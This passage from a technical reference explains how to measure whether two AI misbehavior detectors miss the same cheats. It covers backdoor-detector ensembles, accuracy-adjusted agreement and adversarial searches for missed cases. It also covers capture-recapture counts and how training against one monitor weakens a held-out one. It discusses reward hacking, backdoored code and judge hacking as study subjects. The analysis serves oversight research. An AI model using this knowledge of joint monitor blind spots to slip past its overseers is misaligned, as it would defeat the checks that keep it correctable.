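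Applying the formula to the original A and B shows how much of their overlap could come from shared difficulty. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cheats are easy and 100 are hard. A misses 45 easy cheats and 55 hard ones, which matches its original total of 100, and B misses 15 and 35, which matches its total of 50. If the two detectors are independent within each group, they should jointly miss 45 × 15/900 = 0.75 easy cheats and 55 × 35/100 = 19.25 hard ones, or 20 in all. The original table also has 20 joint misses, so shared difficulty alone could account for the whole excess.

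Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same model to people looking for faults, which is closer to misbehavior detection than writing programs is. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven of them read the code and 36 ran tests. The researchers recorded what share of each group missed each fault, and used those shares to estimate how often a pair of people would miss the same one:

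| Pair | Estimated joint miss rate | If difficulty never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

A reader and a tester together did slightly better than they would have if their misses were independent. Four of the 16 faults involved a rule for labeling train routes, and readers missed 70% of those while testers missed 29%. On the other 12 faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. The covariance was slightly positive in one program (+0.004) and negative in the other (−0.038), but eight faults per program are too few to rely on either sign.

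A developer who trains against a detector that reads code and holds out one that reads activations would like the cases that are hard for one to tend to be easy for the other, but can't assume this. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that a second development method can be very different from the first and still be a poor partner for it, because it is so much less reliable that another program written by the first method would do better.

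### Skill and agreement in 24 backdoor detectors

In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) separated shared difficulty from shared error in actual misbehavior detectors. The detectors were 24 open-weight language models with 0.36 billion to 32 billion parameters, from nine pretraining lineages. Models share a lineage if they descend from the same developer's pretraining, as the Qwen models do. Each model read solutions to programming problems and judged whether they contained a backdoor, meaning code that passes the visible tests but fails on a hidden input. Its suspicion score was the log-odds it gave to "yes". The main test set had 172 backdoored solutions, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 1,203 honest ones. Jha removed the comments from all the solutions because they often named the backdoor.

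Jha measured each detector's skill by the area under the ROC curve at false-alarm rates up to 10%, scaled so that perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.05. Skill ranged from 0.028 to 0.803 across the 24 detectors. Jha measured agreement between two detectors by the correlation between their scores on the backdoored solutions.

More skilled detectors agreed more with the others. The rank correlation (Spearman) between a detector's skill and its average agreement with the other 23 was 0.84. Average agreement rose from 0.04 in the least skilled quarter of pairs to 0.29 in the most skilled. Some of this is a statistical artifact, because a detector whose scores are mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. But the correlation was still 0.65 after Jha controlled for how widely each detector's scores spread, and 0.68 among the 18 detectors that performed above chance.

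To explain the pattern, Jha wrote a detector's standardized score on backdoor i as

score = λ·d(i) + e(i),

where d(i) is how detectable the backdoor is in general, λ is how closely this detector tracks that, and e(i) is the detector's own error. The score correlation of two detectors is then a signal part, the product of their λ's, plus an error part from whatever their own errors have in common. The scores of A and B in the threshold example had a correlation of 0.51. If λ were 0.7 for both, general detectability would account for 0.49 of that and almost nothing would be left. If λ were 0.3 for both, it would account for only 0.09, and the remaining 0.42 would be shared error.

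Nobody can observe d(i) directly, so Jha estimated it for each pair from the average score of the other 22 detectors. The signal part rose with skill, from 0.008 in the weakest quarter of pairs to 0.219 in the strongest, while the error part stayed roughly flat. So good detectors agree largely because they find the same backdoors suspicious, while weak ones disagree because they make different errors.

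Estimating detectability from other detectors could make the argument circular, because skilled detectors may agree with a consensus dominated by skilled detectors. Jha therefore estimated detectability, d(i), from one half of the pool and measured agreement in the other half. The link between skill and the signal part held in both directions (0.72 and 0.42), but the error part was too unstable to support a conclusion. The link reversed when Jha estimated d(i) from only the weaker half of the detectors.

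### Does low agreement help in choosing detectors?

Jha next tested whether agreement predicts how well two detectors work together. For each of the 276 pairs, Jha averaged the two suspicion scores and measured the gain over the better detector alone. The signal part of agreement had a Spearman correlation of −0.25 with this gain, and the error part had a correlation of +0.26. These opposing correlations nearly cancel, so total agreement had a correlation of only +0.05 with gain, even though it is the measure people minimize when they assemble diverse ensembles. The signs were the same in seven of eight evaluations, but the evaluations share detectors, so they are far from independent.

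The positive sign for shared error is odd, since combining detectors should help more when their errors differ. Jha offers no causal explanation, because both parts are confounded with the pair's skill. The sign may be positive because averaging usually reduced performance in this pool, and a partner with nearly the same errors as the better detector reduced it less than a weaker partner with different errors.

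Jha also ran an out-of-sample test, choosing panels of detectors on one attacker's backdoors and evaluating them on backdoors written by six models. The selection rule was skill minus a weight times agreement, so a larger weight put more emphasis on diversity. For panels of three, the results were:

| Selection rule | Skill on the six-attacker set |
|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.733 |
| Three detectors, skill only | 0.723 |
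| Three detectors, weight 1 on low agreement | 0.723 |
| Three detectors, weight 4 on low agreement | 0.440 |
| Three detectors, low agreement only | 0.068 |

Using only the error part of agreement was no better. At a weight of 1 it gave 0.646.

*Ensemble monitoring for AI control* (Koran and colleagues, 2026) had reached a more favorable result. Jha reports that 94.6% of its diverse five-detector ensembles beat a single call to a stronger model at about the same cost. Koran and colleagues compared ensembles with one baseline detector, whereas Jha compared each panel with its own best member. By Koran and colleagues' standard, Jha's best panel of differently prompted copies of one model also showed a 52% gain.

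With 22 detectors, Jha found that agreement was 0.104 higher for pairs from the same lineage than for pairs from different lineages, a gap that looked statistically significant (p = 0.037). Jha then added two detectors from lineages whose earlier members had performed near chance, and the gap fell to 0.064 (p = 0.18). Most of the change came from cross-lineage pairs, whose agreement rose from 0.142 to 0.168. One of the new detectors was fairly skilled, and skilled detectors tend to agree regardless of lineage, so the earlier gap had partly reflected which lineages happened to contain good detectors.

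Choosing a partner from another lineage didn't improve detection either. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that crossing model families barely reduced joint errors. Jha can't rule out a benefit smaller than about one extra backdoor detected in each attacker's set of roughly 128. Jha's study also covers only one kind of sabotage and no detector above 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether agreement keeps rising with skill among the larger models that companies are likely to use.

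For a developer who trains against A, the selection test is a reason not to choose B for its low correlation with A, but it isn't a reason to leave B out. Jha's panels average their members' scores, and a weaker detector can make the average worse while still catching many of the backdoors that the best one misses. The developer would avoid this problem by running B separately after training.

### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

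Another way to deal with skill is to subtract the agreement that two detectors would reach just by being accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both detectors are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which two independent detectors with the same accuracies would agree. Two independent detectors that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of cases, so 82% agreement at those accuracies would not be evidence of shared error. A and B agree on 890 of the 1,000 cheats, or 89%, while the expected agreement given their miss rates is 86%. κ is therefore (0.89 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86), or about 0.21, close to their error correlation of 0.23.

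Goel and colleagues extend error consistency into a measure called CAPA, which also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Distinguishing between wrong answers helps with multiple-choice questions, but a detector can miss a cheat in only one way, and for plain yes-or-no verdicts CAPA reduces to error consistency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler correction, the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong, but this rate would always be 100% for misses.

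Adjusting for accuracy doesn't remove the effect of shared difficulty. Expected agreement is calculated as if an independent model erred on a random subset of cases, which treats every case as equally hard. In the example with 90% easy and 10% hard cheats, κ is 0.25 even though the two detectors are independent within each group.

This complicates one of the paper's main findings, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Two detectors that miss 20% of easy cheats and 55% of hard ones, again independently within each group, have a κ of 0.06. If both improve until they miss only 1% of the easy cheats but still 55% of the hard ones, κ rises to 0.44. It rises because their remaining misses are concentrated on the hard cheats, even though they have acquired no new mistakes in common. Goel and colleagues' trend may well include real convergence, but how much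 can't be determined from κ alone.

Looking at which wrong answers the detectors give can help separate shared difficulty from shared error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models used as judges were all right on 290 items and all wrong on 51, while independence predicts that all nine would be wrong on less than one. Varying difficulty would produce this excess at both extremes. However, about half of the errors on those 51 items were answers of "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items. This looks more like a shared bias than like 51 items that happened to be hard.

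### Predicting shared failures from how models write

All of these measures need cases with known answers, but Tieman and Markou (2026) propose one that doesn't in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers of each pair of models together. Two texts with similar structure take less space when compressed together than two unrelated ones. They then shuffled the bytes of the answers, which preserves only length and the mix of characters, and removed the part of the similarity they could predict from the shuffled versions. They interpret the remainder as a sign of how differently two models produce text, and call it inferred generative-process diversity.

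Across ten benchmarks, more diverse pairs of models tended to give the same wrong answer less often. With the models' accuracy and the difference in meaning between their answers held fixed, the correlation between a pair's diversity and how often it shared wrong answers averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, and the interval for an individual benchmark excluded zero on four. All pairs answered the same questions, so general difficulty can't by itself explain why some pairs shared more wrong answers than others.

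The claim therefore holds on average, but the effect is small. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the controls. The correlation weakens to −0.128 and −0.106 when stronger models measure the difference in meaning, and it also weakens with the common compressors gzip and bzip2. Removing each model's general tendencies strengthens it to between about −0.25 and −0.34. Groups of five models chosen for diversity produced 11.4 wrong majority votes per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy.

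Nobody has shown that this measure works for misbehavior detectors, and it can't be applied to a linear probe, which produces no text to compress. A developer with twenty candidate language models for detector B could use it to shorten the list, but it is much too weak to replace counting how many of A's misses each candidate catches.

### Reporting a pair of detectors

A developer can separate shared difficulty from shared error by sorting the known cheats into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and making a separate two-by-two table for each. The table below shows two pairs of detectors, each with the same overall numbers as the original A and B. The developer has sorted the cheats into 900 that overwrite the tests openly and 100 that disguise the overwriting.

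| | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent within the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, open cheats | 45 | 15 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pair 1, disguised cheats | 55 | 35 | 19 | 19.25 |
| Pair 2, open cheats | 90 | 45 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Pair 2, disguised cheats | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Pair 1 has almost no excess joint misses within either stratum, so its overlap comes from shared difficulty. In pair 2, the disguise makes no difference to either detector, and the error correlation is 0.23 in both strata. Something other than disguise, probably a shared mistake, makes the detectors in pair 2 miss the same cheats.

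The two pairs also behave differently when the mix of cheats changes. If half of all cheats were disguised, pair 1's B would catch only 68% of what A misses, down from 80%, while pair 2's B would still catch 80%. A developer could not predict this difference from the overall table alone.

A report on a pair should therefore give, for each stratum, the number of cheats, each detector's miss rate, the joint miss rate and the error correlation, all at a stated false-alarm rate. If the detectors output scores, the score correlation within each stratum is also useful. The report should also include each detector's own skill. Confidence intervals are most important for strata with few misses, such as Pair 2's disguised cheats, of which A missed only 10.

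If the strata are too coarse, difficulty still varies within them and looks like shared error. In the railway study, sorting the faults into two classes explained only about 40% of the excess joint misses of two code readers, because some faults within each class were much harder to spot than others. A developer could get finer strata from the average score of other detectors, as Jha did, but those detectors have to be competent and should not include A or B.

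Strata built from other detectors' scores can also make a shared error look like difficulty. If those detectors share a mistake with A and B, they will give low scores to all the cheats it affects, and those cheats will fall into the hard stratum. It is safer to base strata on facts about the cheat itself, such as which trick it uses or whether the code hides it, and to use other detectors' scores only to refine them.

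## Disagreement on adversarially found cases

A good detector misses few cheats, even among thousands of known ones, so a developer has few misses to study. To find misses faster, someone can search for misbehavior that A scores as innocent and then check whether B catches it.

Vision researchers turned to searches of this kind because ordinary test cases could not distinguish between good models. Two networks that both read handwritten digits almost perfectly must agree on nearly every ordinary image, so in *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) generated images that one network read as a 7 and another as a 3. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six networks as models of how people judge differences between faces. Pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree singled out a best network, while random and systematically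 varied pairs did not.

### Searching in both directions

For misbehavior detectors, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix both detectors and set their thresholds at the same false-alarm rate.
2. Search for outputs that A scores below its threshold, without consulting B.
3. Confirm by some means other than A and B that each output really is misbehavior, and discard the rest.
4. Score the remaining cases with B.
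5. Repeat with the roles reversed, on the same budget.

The searcher can be a person, a language model that rewrites outputs, or a program that samples many outputs and keeps the ones detector A misses.

The search for adversarial cases must not use B's scores. Golan and colleagues gave an image a high score only if the two networks confidently gave different answers. The equivalent search for detectors would look for cheats that A scores low and B scores high. B would then catch every cheat the search found, no matter how many others could get past both detectors. Golan and colleagues note that an input that fools one network may fool the other in the same way, so that the two don't disagree. For detectors, these inputs are the joint misses, and a search for disagreement excludes them.

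The developer should record the whole search, including the failed attempts, because fifty misses found in 100 attempts suggest a much weaker detector than fifty found in 10,000. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), people tried to write questions that a reading-comprehension model would answer wrongly. They succeeded 59.4% of the time against the weakest of three models and 44.0% of the time against the strongest. The developer should also mark which cases are variants of one another and record both detectors' raw scores, so that it can recompute the results at other thresholds.

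The record should also include how the developer established the true labels, because a search tends to collect cases with doubtful ones. If an honest solution is mislabeled as a cheat, a detector that correctly passes it appears to have missed a cheat. Bartolo and colleagues had up to three other people try each question, and kept only those that at least one of them answered. About 88% of the questions written against the weakest model passed, compared with 83% of those written against the strongest. Suppose a search against A returns 100 supposed cheats, of which 15 are honest. If B flags 68 of the 85 real cheats and none of the honest solutions, its true catch rate is 80%, but without step 3 it would appear to be 68%.

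B's disagreement with A can't replace that check. When the two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, but it may be B. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), researchers generated 1,008 images on which pairs of vision networks disagreed and showed them to 60 people. People's judgments were highly predictable from one another, but none of the four networks agreed with people more often than chance on the images generated to target it.

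The catch rates in the two directions will usually differ. In the earlier table of 1,000 cheats, which involved no search, B caught 80% of A's misses while A caught only 60% of B's. A search can widen the gap. If one detector is much weaker, a search against it can stop at crude cheats that the stronger one easily catches, while a search against the stronger one has to find subtler cheats, which may well fool both. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports results that fit this account. Wrong answers found against two stronger judges partly fooled a judge from another model family, while those found against the weakest judge hardly did. The two rates measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. A developer who trains against A needs the rate at which B catches cheats found against A. The reverse rate helps in deciding which detector to hold out.

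### Why the catch rate belongs to the search

Cases from a search are not a random sample of A's misses. Suppose A's misses fall into several tricks. Let c(t) be the share of trick t that B catches, q(t) the trick's share of the found cases, and w(t) its share of the misses that occur without a search. Then

B's catch rate on found cases = Σ q(t)·c(t), and

B's catch rate on A's natural misses = Σ w(t)·c(t).

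The second line is the conditional detection probability. The two rates are equal if the search finds tricks in their natural proportions, or if B catches every trick equally well. A program that samples from the developer's model and keeps A's misses satisfies the first condition. A search that builds on its own successes generally doesn't, because once a trick works, the searcher produces more of it.

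Suppose a search finds 50 cheats that A misses, and B catches 36 of them, or 72%. Treating the cases as independent gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 84%. On inspection, the 50 cases turn out to be variants of three tricks:

| Trick | Variants found | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 20 |
| Y | 16 | 16 |
| Z | 14 | 0 |

B's verdict depends only on the trick, so the developer has really observed two successes in three trials. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 9% to 99%, and even this assumes the search drew the three tricks at random from all tricks that fool A.

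When verdicts within a group are only partly correlated, survey statisticians use a formula to calculate the effective sample size. For n cases in groups of m, with correlation r between verdicts in the same group, it is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). With 50 cases in three groups, m is about 16.7, and the effective sample size is 3 if r is 1, 3.3 if r is 0.9, and about 6 if r is 0.5. A fourth trick would add about as much information as any of the first three, while another hundred variants of X would add very little.

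The 72% also depends on the mix of tricks in the adversarial sample, which may differ from the mix among A's natural misses, and a larger sample would not fix this. If Z makes up 80% of A's natural misses and X and Y make up 10% each, B catches 20% of those misses. If Z makes up only 10%, B catches 90%.

Real detectors seem to miss cheats in clusters. Wong and colleagues had a language model list surface features of their model's outputs, then tested which features correlated with a judge's mistakes. A few simple features, such as an explanation placed after the code, were more common among the reward hacks that the judge got wrong. The individual correlations were weak, though, so a developer can't rely on such features alone to sort cases by trick.

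Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much an adversarially filtered test set depends on the model used to filter it. They took standard language-understanding test sets and removed the examples that simple classifiers, built on one model's internal representations, answered correctly. They repeated this with 18 models as the adversary. On one test set where most models had scored 80% to 90%, filtering with one of the strongest models left no model above 45%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. Nearly every model fell in the rankings on a set filtered with its own pretrained version, and none rose.

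Phang and colleagues call this last effect unfair, and it is for ranking models, but it is useful for choosing detector B. If a candidate built on the same pretrained model as A does unusually badly on cases found against A, it probably shares some of A's weaknesses, and the developer would want to know that. However, a modest difference between two candidates on one set of found cases could reverse with a different search. Filtering with stronger models also left more examples on which the original human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison would rest partly on cases whose labels are debatable.

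A found case matters more if the model would produce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined language-model judges that sometimes accept a stock phrase in place of an answer. It estimated exposure from how often the judge accepts the phrase and how often the model writes it. For a judge that accepted a phrase 10% of the time and a model that wrote it 4% of the time, the estimate was about one wrongly rewarded response per training step, or 300 over the whole run. Another judge accepted its worst phrase only 1.5% of the time, for an estimate of fewer than 0.17 such responses per step, and the researchers decided it was not worth training against. A developer can weight found tricks in the same way, by sampling from the model before training and counting how often each trick appears. Those weights can shift once training starts. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, explanations after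 the code appeared in 5% of reward hacks without a judge in training and in 29% with one.

A single verified cheat found by adversarial search proves that two detectors can both miss the same cheat, even if such cheats are too rare to appear in a random sample of thousands. Finding none is weaker evidence, because a different searcher or a larger budget might still turn one up.

### Errors that leave no disagreement

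Agreement between two detectors is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of reward hacking by AI agents, used two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labeled 31 runs, most of them difficult. In the 23 clear cases on which the judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label 18 times. If the human labels were right, both judges were wrong on the other five, and comparing their verdicts would not have revealed the errors. The researchers describe this as a targeted audit of disagreements, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy, so 5 in 23 isn't a reliable estimate of how often both judges err in general. Detectors can also make the same mistake because they share evidence. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors reading the same evidence source could be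 fooled together into approving fraud.

No analysis of the two detectors' scores can fix this. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove it in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for judges that score the quality of answers, and the proof carries over to detectors if the true degree of misbehavior replaces quality. Write each detector's score for an output as

A's score = q + b_A + e_A

B's score = q + b_B + e_B

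where q is the truth about that output, b_A and b_B are constant offsets for a given prompt, and e_A and e_B are errors that vary from output to output and average zero. The common part of the error is the average, (e_A + e_B)/2. The part that makes the detectors disagree is the difference, e_A − e_B.

Nothing computed from the two detectors' scores alone, including their correlation, can identify the error they have in common. To see why, let h be any quantity that varies from output to output and averages zero. Adding h to the truth q and subtracting it from both errors, e_A and e_B, leaves both scores unchanged because h cancels. The difference between the errors also stays the same, but their common part changes by −h. Since h could be anything that averages zero, the same scores are compatible with any common error.

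A small example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the offsets are zero and the detectors score two solutions on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Solution | A's score | B's score | Truth, if the detectors are nearly right | Truth, if they share a large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Q | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

If the detectors are nearly right, each is off by half a point and Q is the cheat. If they share a large error, P is the cheat and both detectors have ranked the solutions backwards. In both cases the detectors differ by one point on each solution, and both sets of errors average zero. The shared error also matters because a search for a high average score can exploit it.

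The remedy requires an external measure of the truth, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A developer could subtract the anchor from each detector's score and treat the remainder as that detector's error. But if the anchor is noisy, its noise enters both apparent errors and looks exactly like an error the detectors share. Suppose each detector's error has variance 1 and the two errors have covariance 0.2, so their correlation is also 0.2. An anchor whose noise has variance 1 adds 1 to each variance and to the covariance, which raises the apparent correlation to 1.2/2, or 0.6.

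Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two anchors. The developer computes A's errors relative to one anchor and B's relative to the other, then takes their covariance. Each anchor's noise now appears on only one side of the product. If the two anchors' noise terms are uncorrelated with each other and with the detectors' errors, they average out, leaving the true covariance of 0.2. Computing A's variance with one anchor on each side likewise recovers the true value of 1. In simulations, the method came within 0.002 of the true value at every noise level.

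The difficulty is finding anchors that err independently. If two anchors share a mistake, it still appears in the result as a common error of the detectors. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact test and a held-out judge, rather than two closely related language models. When they compared two learned anchors from different model families, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the anchors disagreed about which answers were better.

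In the coding example, running the code can serve as an anchor. If that test is exact, one anchor is enough because there is no noise to remove. No such test exists for lies or hidden aims, so the developer may have to combine anchors such as human investigation and the results of deliberately planting the behavior. Precision is also a problem. On real math problems, Afrin and Shihab tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guaranteed limit on error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

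### Shared contradictions as a lower bound

Some errors that two detectors share can be found without labels, if the detectors can answer questions. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, whichever one is true. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor.

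In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and jointly accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6 joint errors. The other 4 are hidden because, without labels, the models' answers can look correct. For example, both models might accept "larger" and reject "smaller" in a pair where "smaller" is true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher floor is possible without labels or further assumptions. The only ceiling is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful. For text answers, the median ceiling was 71% to 94%, depending on the dataset, while the joint error rates were 2% to 33%.

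A low floor doesn't show that two detectors rarely err together, because the share of joint errors it certifies depends heavily on the detector. In text answers, the floor covered 71% to 98% of the joint errors, partly because the models answered yes too often. Without that bias, it covered 30% to 78%. For linear probes on three of the datasets, it covered only 5% to 39%. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which made their answers consistent, so the probes' remaining errors were mostly ones the floor doesn't count.

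To apply the floor to misbehavior, a developer could ask each detector separately whether a solution overwrote its tests and whether it left them alone. If both detectors answer yes to both questions, both have made an error, but the developer can't tell whether it was a miss or a false alarm without knowing whether the solution cheated. The floor therefore applies to joint misses and joint false alarms combined, not to the joint miss rate alone. It also can't be used on a probe that produces only one suspicion score for each output, because such a probe can't be asked the opposite question.

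Developers who have some labels can target human review more precisely. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models' mass-mean probes both accepted and trained a classifier to rank them by how likely they were to be false. Within a dataset, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.82 within a dataset but fell to around 0.65 on new datasets. A simpler ranking based on the two models' logistic probes, which were trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better within a dataset, with an AUROC of 0.90. A stronger detector may therefore be the best way to find the errors that two weak detectors share.

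### Estimating how many cheats both detectors missed

Capture-recapture can in principle estimate how many cheats in a batch of outputs got past both detectors. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose A flags 80 true cheats and B flags 60, with 48 flagged by both. Together they have found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different cheats. B caught 48 of the 80 cheats that A caught, or 60%. If B also catches 60% of all cheats, its 60 catches imply a total of 60/0.6 = 100, so 8 cheats got past both. In general, the estimate is

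N̂ = (A's catches × B's catches) / (cheats that both catch).

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind this formula. The population must stay fixed, every member must be equally easy to catch, the two catches must be independent, and nobody may misidentify a member. A fixed batch of outputs satisfies the first, but detectors are likely to violate the next two because some cheats are harder to catch than others and detectors can share errors.

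Both violations usually make the estimate too low. Let a and b be the shares of all cheats that A and B catch, and let k be the covariance between their catches. Both detectors then catch a share ab + k, and the estimate comes out near N × ab/(ab + k), where N is the true number. If k is positive, this is less than N. The cheats that A catches are then easier than average for B, so B's 60% success rate on them overstates its success on the rest. The same observed counts of 80, 60 and 48 are compatible with very different totals:

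| True number of cheats | Joint misses | Share of A's misses that B catches | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0 | 100% | −0.28 |
| 100 | 8 | 60% | 0 |
| 115 | 23 | 34% | 0.24 |
| 130 | 38 | 24% | 0.35 |
| 200 | 108 | 10% | 0.53 |

Correlations of 0.25 to 0.4 were common among the models that Gorbett and colleagues tested. At a correlation of 0.35, joint misses are nearly five times the estimate, and B catches less than a quarter of what A misses.

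The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this. For these counts it runs from about 92 to 108, which covers chance variation but assumes independence. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the method with two automated classifiers that flagged 49 and 56 markets out of 2,000, with 30 in common, and estimated a total of 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. Because the same markets were probably easy for both classifiers to detect, the paper treated the result as a diagnostic instead of a count. A developer could do the same. If A and B are positively correlated, as most pairs of detectors seem to be, the estimate of 100 is best read as a rough minimum.

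False alarms instead raise the estimate. If B flags 75 outputs and 15 of them are honest, using all 75 gives a total of 125 instead of 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) measured this effect while counting how often pieces of computer-checked mathematics refer to one another, where the true count was available. False matches inflated the estimates by 14% and 22%. False alarms and correlated misses can also cancel out and produce a plausible number by accident, so someone has to verify every flagged case before using the formula.

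A third detector helps only partly. With three detectors, the developer can see how the catches of any two overlap among the cheats that the third one caught. But estimating how many cheats all three missed still requires an assumption about how those cheats relate to the ones that were caught. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that this assumption cannot be tested with data from the detectors' lists of catches. Two models can fit the observed counts identically and give arbitrarily different totals. They advise against producing an estimate if nobody can justify an assumption for the case at hand.

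Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents, using several incomplete logs in place of detectors. In a live system whose logs lost records through real outages, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 runs that Theodoro excluded for integrity problems. This accuracy depended on a record of the system's final state, which did not pass through the components that failed. Without that record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation, Theodoro made the other logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show. The intervals hardly widened, but they contained the true number only 19% of the time. For detectors, this suggests that an extra list helps if it comes from a very different kind of check, and that you can't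 tell from the method's output when the check isn't different enough.

The developer can guarantee independence by making one of the lists a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) shows that the basic formula is then valid even if the other list is unrepresentative. Suppose the batch contains 130 cheats, of which A flagged 80, and careful reviewers examine a random tenth of all outputs. They find 13 cheats, 8 of which A had flagged. The estimate is 80 × 13/8 = 130, and correlation between A and B does not bias it. It is imprecise, with a standard error of about 22, because the sample contains only 13 cheats. About four of the 13 would be cheats that both detectors missed.

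## How pressure on the first detector reaches the second

Joint miss rates, correlations and catch rates all describe cheats that exist before training, but training against A favors cheats that A scores as less suspicious. Any selection or training that does this puts optimization pressure on A. In the mildest kind, someone samples several outputs and keeps the one that A scores lowest, without changing the model. Since the outputs already exist, it is fairly easy to calculate how much of the pressure on A reaches B.

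### Keeping the least suspicious of K cheats

The model and numbers in this subsection are this reference's own illustration. Suppose the suspicion scores of A and B across cheats follow a joint normal distribution with score correlation r. If each score is measured in standard deviations from its mean, then

B's score = r × (A's score) + √(1 − r²) × (a part unrelated to A's score).

Someone draws K cheats at random and keeps the one that A scores lowest. This choice doesn't depend on the part of B's score that is unrelated to A's, so that part still averages zero. So if A's expected score falls by d, B's falls by r·d.

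The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean on average. With K = 100, B's expected score falls by nothing if r is 0, by 0.75 if r is 0.3, and by 1.76 if r is 0.7. Suppose B's threshold is two standard deviations below its mean on cheats, so that B misses 2.3% of cheats before any selection. The table gives its miss rate on the cheats that survive selection by A:

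| K | Fall in A's score | B's miss rate, r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3% | 6% | 13% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 10% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3% | 19% | 82% |

A's score falls slowly as K grows. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 lowers it by only another 1.3 standard deviations, but at r = 0.7 that is enough for B to go from catching most of the selected cheats to missing most of them.

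The same model shows why a conditional detection probability can overstate how often B will catch cheats that A misses. In the earlier example with 1,000 cheats, A and B had a score correlation of about 0.51, and B caught 80% of the cheats that A missed. If someone instead takes 100 cheats and keeps the one that A scores lowest, B catches it only about 66% of the time. The cheats that A ordinarily misses score an average of 1.8 standard deviations below A's mean, and many are only just under the threshold. The selected cheats average 2.5 below, and because the two detectors' scores are correlated, B tends to score them lower too.

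### A predicted coupling slope

The coupling slope is how far B's score on cheats falls for each unit that training lowers A's. Aether Research introduced it in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* and estimated it from the results of training runs. The selection model predicts the slope before any training.

Let σ_A and σ_B be the standard deviations of the two detectors' raw scores across cheats. In raw units, the expected score from B for a cheat with a given score from A is

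B's mean + b × (A's score − A's mean), where b = r·σ_B/σ_A.

This is the ordinary regression line of B's score on A's. Averaging it over the selected cheats shows that B's mean falls by b times as much as A's mean. This result does not depend on K, so under this model the coupling slope equals the regression slope b however strong the pressure is.

A developer can estimate b from known cheats and then compare it with what happens in training. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for A's scores and 0.1 for B's, and r is 0.6. Then b is 0.3. If training lowers A's average score on cheats from 0.9 to 0.5, B's average should fall by 0.12, for example from 0.80 to 0.68.

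The prediction requires that B's expected score follow a straight line in A's score and that training not change that line. The scores don't have to be normally distributed. Training is more likely to break the second condition than the first.

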